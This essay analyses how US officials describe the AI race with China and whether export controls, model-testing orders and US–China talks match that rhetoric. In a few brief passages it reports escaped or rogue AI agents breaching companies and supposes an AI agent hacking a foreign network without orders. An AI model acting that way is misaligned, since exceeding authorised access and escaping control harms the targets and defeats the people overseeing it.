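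### Why every month counts

By 2026 Sacks was speaking more urgently about the race. At Davos in January he called the doomers' outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and said he feared that a "fit of pessimism" would lead to too much regulation. If the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." He cited survey figures showing that 83 percent of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

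On 8 June, Sacks warned that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was objecting to an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

This seems to contradict the August 2025 post, because a month should matter little if nobody is about to leap ahead. Sacks could reply that power comes from people using AI, and that a country can gain or lose users every month. As long as American models are better, more foreign developers build on them, and each one is then a little less likely to switch later. Many small advantages could add up to leadership without any sudden leap. His worry about pessimism also fits this account, because people who distrust a technology are slower to adopt it.

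In cybersecurity, a lead of months matters whatever one thinks about adoption, because each month gives organizations such as hospitals and power companies more time to prepare. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, an interview from shortly before Trump's meeting with Xi in May 2026, Sacks predicted that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so". He wanted Americans to use the time to scan their software for hidden flaws and repair them.

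Sacks's views on the race don't support his argument against testing models before their release. If adoption decides the race, price, reliability and salesmanship probably matter more than a lead of a few weeks. He wrote in his August post that open-source models offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and that many customers will find this attractive. Those customers are already choosing models somewhat behind the frontier. A delay of a few weeks would be disastrous only if the leader were about to pull away for good, which is the theory he rejects.

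His argument also depends on leads being both easy to lose and hard to overcome. In August 2025 he stressed how easily companies overtook one another, but in December he said it was hard to catch up. Both can be true if rivals can easily match a model but not an ecosystem. In that case, the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models is a poor measure of who is winning.

Sacks's argument is stronger against a slow regulator. Trials and approval for new drugs often take years, and an agency that took that long to review each AI model would cause a delay several times longer than a nine-month lead. The effect of testing on the lead depends on how long the tests take, but Sacks seldom distinguishes quick tests from long ones.

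### Estimates of the lead over China

Officials have put very different numbers on the American lead, partly because they were measuring different things.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sacks | Three to six months | DeepSeek's R1 against OpenAI's o1 |
| June 2025 | Sacks | About two years | Chip design |
| Undated | Vance | Twelve months, "maybe two years" | Hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent |
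| November 2025 | Kahl, out of office | About six months | The best models |
| May 2026 | Sacks, out of the czar post | About six months | Time until Chinese and other models have advanced cyber capabilities |
| June 2026 | Sacks | Six to nine months | The AI race in general |
| July 2026 | Sacks | "At or near the frontier" | Kimi K3 on benchmarks |
| July 2026 | Trump | "Substantially number one" | Not stated |
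| September 2026 | Trump | "By a lot" | Not stated |

Sacks based his January 2025 figure on release dates, as he explained in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He judged R1 to be about as capable as o1, which had come out roughly four months earlier. Release dates don't show how long either company had its model before releasing it, or how quickly China could have matched o1 on its own. Sacks also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, or trained its own models on their answers. If so, the four months partly reflect how fast a follower can copy, and a follower that relies on copying will have trouble taking the lead.

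Sacks's figure for the American lead was slightly higher in June 2026 than in January 2025, but he didn't say how he arrived at the later number, so the lead may not have grown. His remark about Kimi K3 five weeks later doesn't necessarily mean that the lead had vanished, because a Chinese model can top one test while American models stay ahead on most others.

Sacks's estimate, a lead of a few months that would shrink if Washington regulates, is also the most useful one for his argument. A very large lead would weaken the case for hurrying, and a lead that had disappeared would reflect badly on Trump's policy. That doesn't make his estimate wrong, and Kahl, who has no stake in Trump's policy, arrived at a similar one. Only Trump's two statements differ from the other estimates.

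### Sacks after the White House

Sacks remained influential after he left the czar's post, and he was willing to differ from the president. Reuters reported that he had urged the United States to "declare victory and get out" of the Iran war, a position rare among prominent figures in the administration. But on AI, he kept making the case he had made in office.

Sacks needed to press this argument because the government was moving the other way. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two directives that Trump issued in June. Sacks responded that AI had become "the new climate change", with people calling for government intervention to prevent an imminent catastrophe on very little evidence. He added that he was open to evidence and that the government should act "if there's actually a problem". Trump made the same comparison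 at the United Nations three months later, but without that qualification.

When Kimi K3 came out in July, Sacks called the news "concerning". He wrote in a post that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal approval of new models, and that "this is how you lose the AI race". Axios read the post as a possible response to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

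Kimi K3 is weak evidence for that answer. When Moonshot released it, the federal arrangement for sharing models before release was voluntary, and Anthropic's plan was only a proposal. China had therefore come close to the frontier while American companies worked under the light rules Sacks favored, so approval rules can't have slowed them down. His warning about the future may still be right. Axios also pointed out that American regulators can't control what a Chinese laboratory releases. Sacks could use this to argue that American rules won't keep dangerous models off the internet, and his opponents could use it to argue for an agreement with Beijing.

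In August Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The argument sharpened in September, when Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown and Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This reads more like a dare than an endorsement, and Bolt (2026) understood it that way in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, though NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) took it to mean that Sacks backed the idea of a slowdown. On 14 September, Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*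 (2026). Two days later, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), he suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

Sacks has a fair point that a company that believes its product could kill everyone doesn't need a law before it stops building it. But he ignores the reason companies give for wanting a common rule, which is that any company that stops alone will be overtaken by competitors that don't. Sacks makes the same argument about the United States and China. His dare is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June. If every month counts, he shouldn't want the leading American laboratories to stop for a few months, though he probably didn't expect them to accept.

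### Jay Clayton, the new czar

Clayton, the intelligence director, took over the czar's post after it had been vacant for six months. He is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. He had led the intelligence agencies only since 3 August 2026, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Sacks came from venture capital, so choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump had begun to see AI more as a security matter, or at least wanted it to look that way.

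Clayton has said little about the stakes. In a CNBC interview in September, he called super intelligence, in Trump's sense of the term, a "national security issue". He rejected a pause because other countries would carry on, and said he didn't think any American should consider one a good strategy. Vance made the same argument to Ross Douthat, but also raised the prospect of enslavement. Clayton didn't say what would happen if China got ahead or whether the United States could recover.

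Clayton's written answers to senators in July are just as guarded. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), he promised to help keep adversaries from using advanced AI models against the country. The committee's chairman made the strongest claim in the exchange, calling AI "a bedrock capability for 21st century militaries" and predicting that countries with ample computing power would gain tangible battlefield advantages. Trump has suggested that China is running a campaign against American data centers, and the chairman asked whether this was plausible, or even probable. Clayton replied that he didn't know whether any intelligence reporting on it existed, because he had not yet been confirmed.

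Clayton's new position gives him less power than the title suggests. Stan points out that the Super Intelligence Force has no budget or legal authority. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ferguson opened the investigation into the escaped AI agents, so he now has to coordinate with companies he is investigating.

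### Advisers who disagree about AGI

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI who worked with Sacks on the Action Plan, shared his doubts about AGI. After the release of GPT-5, Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. He has judged the AI race by market share, meaning how much of the world's AI runs on American chips and models. The country can lose market share one year and regain it the next, so Krishnan comes closest of any adviser to treating the loss of the American lead as an economic setback.

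His verdict on AGI was premature, because one disappointing release can't disprove a claim about the next several years, though it can show that a particular forecast was too optimistic. Sacks made the same case in a post that weekend but was more careful, adding that things could change.

Dean Ball, who was a policy adviser in the White House science office until August 2025 and drafted much of the Action Plan, came to a different conclusion. In December 2025 he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years. He took seriously the threat of AI being used in bioweapons research, and worried about the imbalance of power if AI companies became worth tens of trillions of dollars. He still opposed most regulation for the time being, because he thought it was too early to know which rules would help.

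The Action Plan doesn't discuss AGI, but Ball's case shows that its drafters didn't necessarily dismiss the idea. Like Ben Buchanan, Ball was more explicit about very capable AI after he left government. His timetable is much looser, though. Buchanan expected something close to AGI before January 2029, while superintelligence in 2044 would still fit Ball's forecast.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has spoken more about who should govern AI than about how capable it will become. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Trump denounced a "globalist scheme" at UN headquarters a year later. In early 2026, Kratsios shared a stage with Sacks, who said in the recording published by All-In that Trump declaring an AI race reminded him of Kennedy declaring a space race. Unlike Trump, Kennedy specified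 what would count as winning.

### The cabinet

Cabinet members have used stronger comparisons than the specialists. In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race "the next Manhattan Project". Sacks told Hewitt in December that the nuclear analogy was overstretched, three weeks after Trump had used it in the Genesis Mission order. Wright and Sacks may disagree less than these remarks suggest, because Wright may have been thinking more of the scale of the effort than of the power of the weapon. He runs the laboratories that grew out of the original project, and he was announcing plans to put data centers on their land.

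Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning the race "non-negotiable" when the Action Plan came out. He said American dominance would promote prosperity and protect economic and national security. "Non-negotiable" rules out accepting defeat but doesn't describe what defeat would be. Scott Bessent's phrase "an AI superpower" doesn't either, since it is a claim about where the United States stands today.

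In September 2025, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the real existential threat was not a degree of global warming but the possibility of losing the AI arms race for lack of electricity. No other member of Trump's cabinet has so plainly called a Chinese lead in AI an existential threat. Burgum presumably meant a threat to the survival of the United States as a free or secure country. He did not suggest that AI itself might escape control.

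Burgum's words fit the existential reading, though he mostly talks about power plants when he discusses AI. He was arguing for more fossil fuel production, and he chose "existential" partly to counter its use by people who worry about the climate. He did not describe how a country that lost the race would cease to exist. But he has returned to the subject often, and in the clip from the Brookings discussion he said the country "cannot lose".

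### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force and told the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The department would also require suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, which was the central issue in the later dispute with Anthropic.

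On loss of control, Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. Sacks treats the idea of AI disobeying people as science fiction, but Hegseth accepts that military AI may not fully do what its users want and considers that risk worth taking.

He is probably right about many uses. A program that sometimes misfiles a supply order does little harm, and an army that waits for perfection will never adopt anything. But if a system chooses targets or defends a network by itself, one serious failure could do more harm than months of delay. A general rule that speed matters more than misalignment doesn't separate these cases. NSPM-11, which Trump signed five months later, did require the government's own AI to be reliable and controllable.

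The intelligence agencies have been more measured about China's aims. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that Beijing almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They expected the Chinese military to use large language models to deceive, create fake news, imitate real people and attack networks. These uses are serious but don't require AGI. A country can lose and regain the position of "most influential" power, so the agencies' wording fits a strategic loss better than a decisive lead.

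The differences in how Trump's officials talked about AI mostly follow their jobs. Krishnan and Sacks, who dealt with technology companies, talked about customers and ecosystems. Burgum and Wright, who are responsible for energy, compared AI to arms races and atom bombs. The intelligence agencies listed specific things China might do. The officials who used the most dramatic language gave the least explanation of how AI would produce the result they feared.

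## Do the government's decisions match its words?

Biden and Trump have both refused to let China buy the best American AI chips, although the ban costs American companies a lot of money. Officials worried only about markets would have little reason to do that. But Trump has also let Nvidia sell China older chips in return for a share of the revenue, and his cabinet has treated some export controls as something to bargain with. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with a belief that if China got ahead, it would stay ahead for good.

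### The test

A decision that loses money or votes is better evidence of belief than a speech. An administration that thought a Chinese lead would be decisive should deny China computing power, guard the weights of American models, and make large sacrifices to stay ahead, such as losing sales and quarreling with allies. One that expected an economic setback should sell chips to anyone who will pay and win market share before Chinese companies do. One that feared a strategic loss should hold back the most dangerous technology but bargain over the rest, because it could recover from a mistake.

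The test is imperfect because officials who agree about the stakes may disagree about whether a policy works. An official who thought a Chinese lead would be permanent could still favor selling chips to China if he expected a ban to push it into making better ones. The reasons officials give therefore matter as well as their decisions.

### Biden's chip controls

In October 2022, Biden's Commerce Department barred companies from selling China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell below the limits. The department banned those too in October 2023, and in December 2024 it extended the ban to the high-speed memory that AI chips need. China retaliated the next day by stopping exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

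Biden took his biggest step on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office, with a worldwide rule on chip exports usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost without limit. Most others, including Switzerland and Poland, would face caps, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed shut out. The rule also introduced controls on exporting the weights of certain AI models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

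The rule comes closer than any other decision by either president to passing the test for a decisive lead. Biden was prepared to offend friendly governments and have American companies lose sales in order to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Little in his national security memorandum, where he warned of a serious loss but not a permanent one, suggested he would go so far. But he faced almost none of the consequences, because companies didn't have to comply until 15 May, when Trump would be president. The rule is therefore better evidence of what Biden's advisers thought right than of what they would have given up for it.

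### Trump withdraws the worldwide rule

Two days before that deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce Biden's rule. Companies and allied governments had protested, and the department argued that the rule would burden American firms and insult dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. It promised a replacement but, according to Morrison Foerster, never fully defined it. For the next 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts of the older guidance still applied.

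In July 2025 Trump made exporting American AI a national policy. In *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order he signed the day the Action Plan came out, he wrote that the world's adoption of American AI would secure "our continued technological dominance". The order also aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

These decisions apply the Action Plan's theory of market share, and they fit the reading that officials see losing the lead to China as an economic setback. But they are weaker evidence for that reading than they seem, because the intended customers were third countries, and even an official who feared a decisive Chinese lead might welcome those sales. Sales to China itself are harder to reconcile with that fear.

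### The H20 and the H200

Trump began by tightening export controls on China. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's limits. Sales stopped, and Nvidia warned investors that it would lose billions of dollars. In July the administration reversed its decision. In August Trump called the H20 obsolete and confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the chip in China. He said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down.

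On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has several times the H20's computing power. The government's share would be 25 percent. He held back the newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation due to follow them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set out the terms:

- It would judge applications case by case instead of presuming to refuse them.
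- Independent laboratories in the United States would test the chips before shipment, and the government would collect its share as a tariff when they entered the country.
- A company could ship China no more than half the volume that it sold to American customers.

On the day Trump announced that he would allow sales of H200 chips to China, federal prosecutors in Texas revealed a case against a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips there. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said that the country that controls AI technology "will control the future". His words suggest that a lead in AI would be decisive, but Trump's decision would let China legally buy one of the chips the network was accused of smuggling.

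The most revealing term is the 25 percent revenue share, which makes most sense if the government sees the sale as business. If an H200 in a Chinese data center endangers the United States, a payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce the danger. The charge also works against American security if the sale is meant to help by keeping China dependent, because it makes the chip less attractive to sell or to buy.

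### Should China depend on American chips?

Officials defended selling AI chips to China on strategic grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that China would get only the fourth-best American chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Sacks argued that a ban would give the whole Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, which could then use the profits to improve its products and compete with Nvidia in other countries.

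This reasoning has some merit. Engineers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch. R. David Edelman said in the Brookings discussion that chip restrictions were among the pressures that had forced the Chinese to make AI more efficient, and that efficiency might matter as much as being at the frontier.

Hawks in Congress and Washington think tanks replied that China did not intend to stay dependent. It was already funding its own chip industry and would buy from Nvidia only until that industry was ready. In the meantime, every chip sold would give Chinese laboratories more of the computing power they lacked. The hawks also denied that the H20 was obsolete. It is slow at training new models, but its large amount of fast memory makes it good at running finished ones.

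Beijing's behavior supported the hawks' argument that selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on American technology. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. That December, Sacks himself said that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

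The hawks also have good evidence on computing power, at least in the short run. Kyle Chan told Brookings that, in the near term, export controls were slowing Chinese laboratories and making it harder for them to train models on the American scale. The longer-term effect depends on how quickly Huawei and others improve.

Officials who wanted China to depend on the United States should have preferred renting out chips to selling them, because an American supplier can cut off a customer who rents, while a chip sold to a Shanghai data center will keep working even if Washington changes its policy. Trump did almost the opposite when he allowed sales of the H200 in 2025 and his administration restricted rentals in 2026.

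### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use advanced American chips in data centers outside China, because the ban covered only physical shipments. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, or to foreign companies with a Chinese parent. The rule treats customers from other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

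Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 or H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers far smaller numbers of chips than frontier training uses.

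Other provisions close some obvious loopholes. A company can't stay under the limit by splitting the work among linked data centers, and a data center needs a license if it takes on large Chinese customers after buying its chips. Sellers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. It mentioned threats to national security, but also its commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". It did not say what China might do with a lead.

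The restriction could slow Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. An official who feared a decisive Chinese lead would welcome such a delay.

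The same official would be less pleased that the rule also formally repeals most of Biden's worldwide rule, including its export control on model weights. The repeal changed little in practice, since the government had not been enforcing that control and an export license requirement wouldn't prevent theft. Still, the Trump administration tightened its control over chips while giving up Biden's export control on models, even though stolen weights could erase the American lead.

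The timing suggests that politics influenced the rule. A week earlier, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

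Before the scandal, though, the House had passed a 2025 bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

### Sharing advanced models with the government

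Trump's main decision on oversight came after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company limited who could use it. In response, officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support.

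On 21 May 2026, with executives already on their way to Washington for the ceremony, Trump put off signing the order. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes him crediting AI with bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and saying the order "could have been a blocker".

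Twelve days later he signed a weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works as follows:

1. Security agencies develop a secret set of tests for a model's hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
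4. The government and the developer together choose partners to receive the model early, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory license for new models.

His reason for the delay in May fits the market theory better, although it sounds like a belief in a decisive lead. Testing a model before release delays its sale more than it delays research, because the company can use the model in its own laboratory and keep training the next one while the government examines it. Waiting would therefore set the company back little in a race toward self-improving AI, but in a race for customers, a 90-day wait would use up a third to a half of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks estimated in June.

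In some ways the government was stricter than the order. Kahn cites press reports that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. Officials did not examine OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests showed it was almost as capable. Kahn calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model.

The White House finished its testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It still hadn't published the document in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still secret by October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the system as "de facto" licensing. It was unclear which models the framework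 covered and whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments.

Limiting access to Mythos suggests that the administration fears a strategic loss, in this case from hackers as much as from China. If it cared only about market share, it would hardly stop an American company from offering its best product to more customers. However, the order is about hacking and doesn't address the risk that a model might escape human control.

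Trump came closer to expressing that concern on 29 September, when he and leaders of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", a week after he had mocked warnings about AI at the United Nations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the terms. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure that the models don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee would each check the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Signing it therefore committed him to little and is weak evidence that he shares the companies' fears.

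### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

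In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The NSA's request conflicts with what other officials have said about pauses. In September, Jay Clayton rejected a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar objection to slowing this research, arguing that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026).

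The NSA may have judged the spread of the findings more dangerous than China making the same discoveries first. It may also have wanted to use them, since breaking foreign codes is part of its work. In either case, the NSA would be treating frontier AI as a matter of national security, which is more consistent with fearing a strategic loss than an economic setback. But this was a reported request from a single agency, and it doesn't show what Trump or his cabinet think about a lasting lead.

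### Talks with China

Biden and Xi made the clearest commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a political promise, without a treaty or inspections. Sacks later pointed to it as a success. Fox Business paraphrased him as saying that the two countries had agreed to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems, but the promise was narrower and would still allow AI to help detect a missile launch or advise the person making the decision.

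Before Trump met Xi in May 2026, Sacks expected little from talks on AI because each country still had to protect itself from the other. He thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wanted "rogue actors" to misuse AI. He also thought it would be useful just to learn how the Chinese were thinking.

On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held their "first dialogue" on AI during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden's officials had already discussed AI with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade arrangement.

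During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical statements on the dialogue and the channel. Neither quoted passage defines an "incident". A definition would matter if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders and Beijing had to decide whether it was an attack.

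The statements differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. But China's State Council wrote "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Urgent* (2026). Because the governments described even a change of name differently, their spoken agreements need to be treated with caution.

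After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Trump had mentioned only "joint guardrails". No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

| Meeting | What both governments wrote down | What one side said or wrote |
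|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Sacks's broader description, in 2026 |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | White House: the leaders will call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military decisions made with AI | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans always involved in military decisions. China: AI "always under human control" |

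Bessent's version would cover far more than the promise Biden obtained, since armed forces use AI to choose targets, plan supplies and defend networks. It is also much vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by approving each strike or by switching a system on and leaving it to run. The Chinese phrase about human control is vague in the same way, and it doesn't mention the military. The promise from Lima remains the firmest limit the two governments share until both publish the same wording.

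Talks with China are consistent with every view of the stakes. Officials who worried only about markets would talk to China about standards, and officials who feared a decisive lead might still want its help in preventing a loss of control over AI. Sullivan and Feldman recommend such cooperation even in the scenario where a lead matters most. The choice of negotiators is slightly better evidence of how officials see the stakes. Trump's government discussed AI in the trade talks, and its treasury secretary announced the understanding on military decisions.

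### Scoring the decisions

| Decision | Closest reading | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's chip controls, 2022–2024 | Strategic loss or decisive lead | Officials' stated reason at first was China's military use of chips |
| Biden's worldwide rule, January 2025 | Decisive lead | His successor would bear the costs |
| Withdrawal of that rule and the export order, May and July 2025 | Economic setback | The customers were third countries |
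| H20 sales with a 15 percent share, August 2025 | Economic setback | Officials said they wanted China to be dependent |
| H200 sales with a 25 percent share, December 2025 | Economic setback | Trump withheld the newer chips |
| Order on advanced models, June 2026 | Strategic loss | Sharing is voluntary and the tests cover only hacking |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Strategic loss | It restricts computing power but drops the control on weights |
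| NSA request, December 2026 | Strategic loss | One agency made it, and the companies announced no pause |
| Talks with China, 2024–2026 | Any | Almost any government would talk |

Biden's decisions were tougher than his public statements. He and his vice president seldom mentioned China and AI together, but his Commerce Department restricted chip exports to most of the world. Trump's decisions have been milder than his talk of dominance and winning a race, since he has let companies sell China some of the chips it needs to catch up.

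The economic reading doesn't explain everything Trump did, though. China is a huge market for chips and Nvidia has wanted to sell there, but Trump has still blocked sales of the newest generation, at a real cost to American companies. He seems to think a Chinese lead would be dangerous enough to justify blocking some sales, but not all of them.

### Were there other reasons?

Trade bargaining explains much of the record on chip exports, regardless of what officials believed about AI. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip, and Lutnick linked the sales to an agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets. American factories needed those magnets, and China had limited exports of them that spring. That autumn, Trump and Xi made a wider deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade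 Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises to lift controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In return, Washington suspended for a year a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

Officials who trade away an export control evidently value what they get in return more. This is evidence against a belief in a decisive lead, but it isn't conclusive, because weapons also contain rare earths and a government might give up some chips to keep its missile factories running. The remote-access rule is also hard to square with the bargaining explanation. The administration released it as Trump was leaving for Asia to see Xi, when it risked annoying him, which makes little sense unless the aim was to gain leverage.

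Company lobbying better explains the delay of the order on advanced models. Sacks called Trump on the day Trump postponed the signing, and reportedly warned that voluntary testing would in effect become licensing. Kahn reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who were both developing advanced models, but Musk publicly denied pressing Trump to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS. Sacks had already left the czar's post, though Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) still described him as an adviser.

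But Anthropic and OpenAI favored the order that the callers opposed, so company lobbying doesn't explain which side Trump would listen to. Many voters also disagreed with the callers. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking for the same thing. The order Trump signed in June gave each side something.

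Officials also disagreed with each other. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving medicines, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. In November, Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Commerce replied in a joint statement with the Justice Department that it had been investigating the company since 2024.

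Trump told reporters that he understood both sides, and suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security is part of Lutnick's department, but in its press release on the remote-access rule, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. So the rule may show that Bessent won an argument, not that the administration had changed its mind about China.

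If this last explanation is right, and different officials made different decisions for different reasons, the record doesn't show a single belief about a Chinese lead. It is better evidence about Trump, who could have overruled any of them and has usually settled for a compromise. He will soon have to choose again. Lawmakers were seeking his approval in early December for stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). By 17 February 2027, data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must also obtain licenses to continue. If the administration approves most of these licenses, the rule will have done little to deny China computing power.

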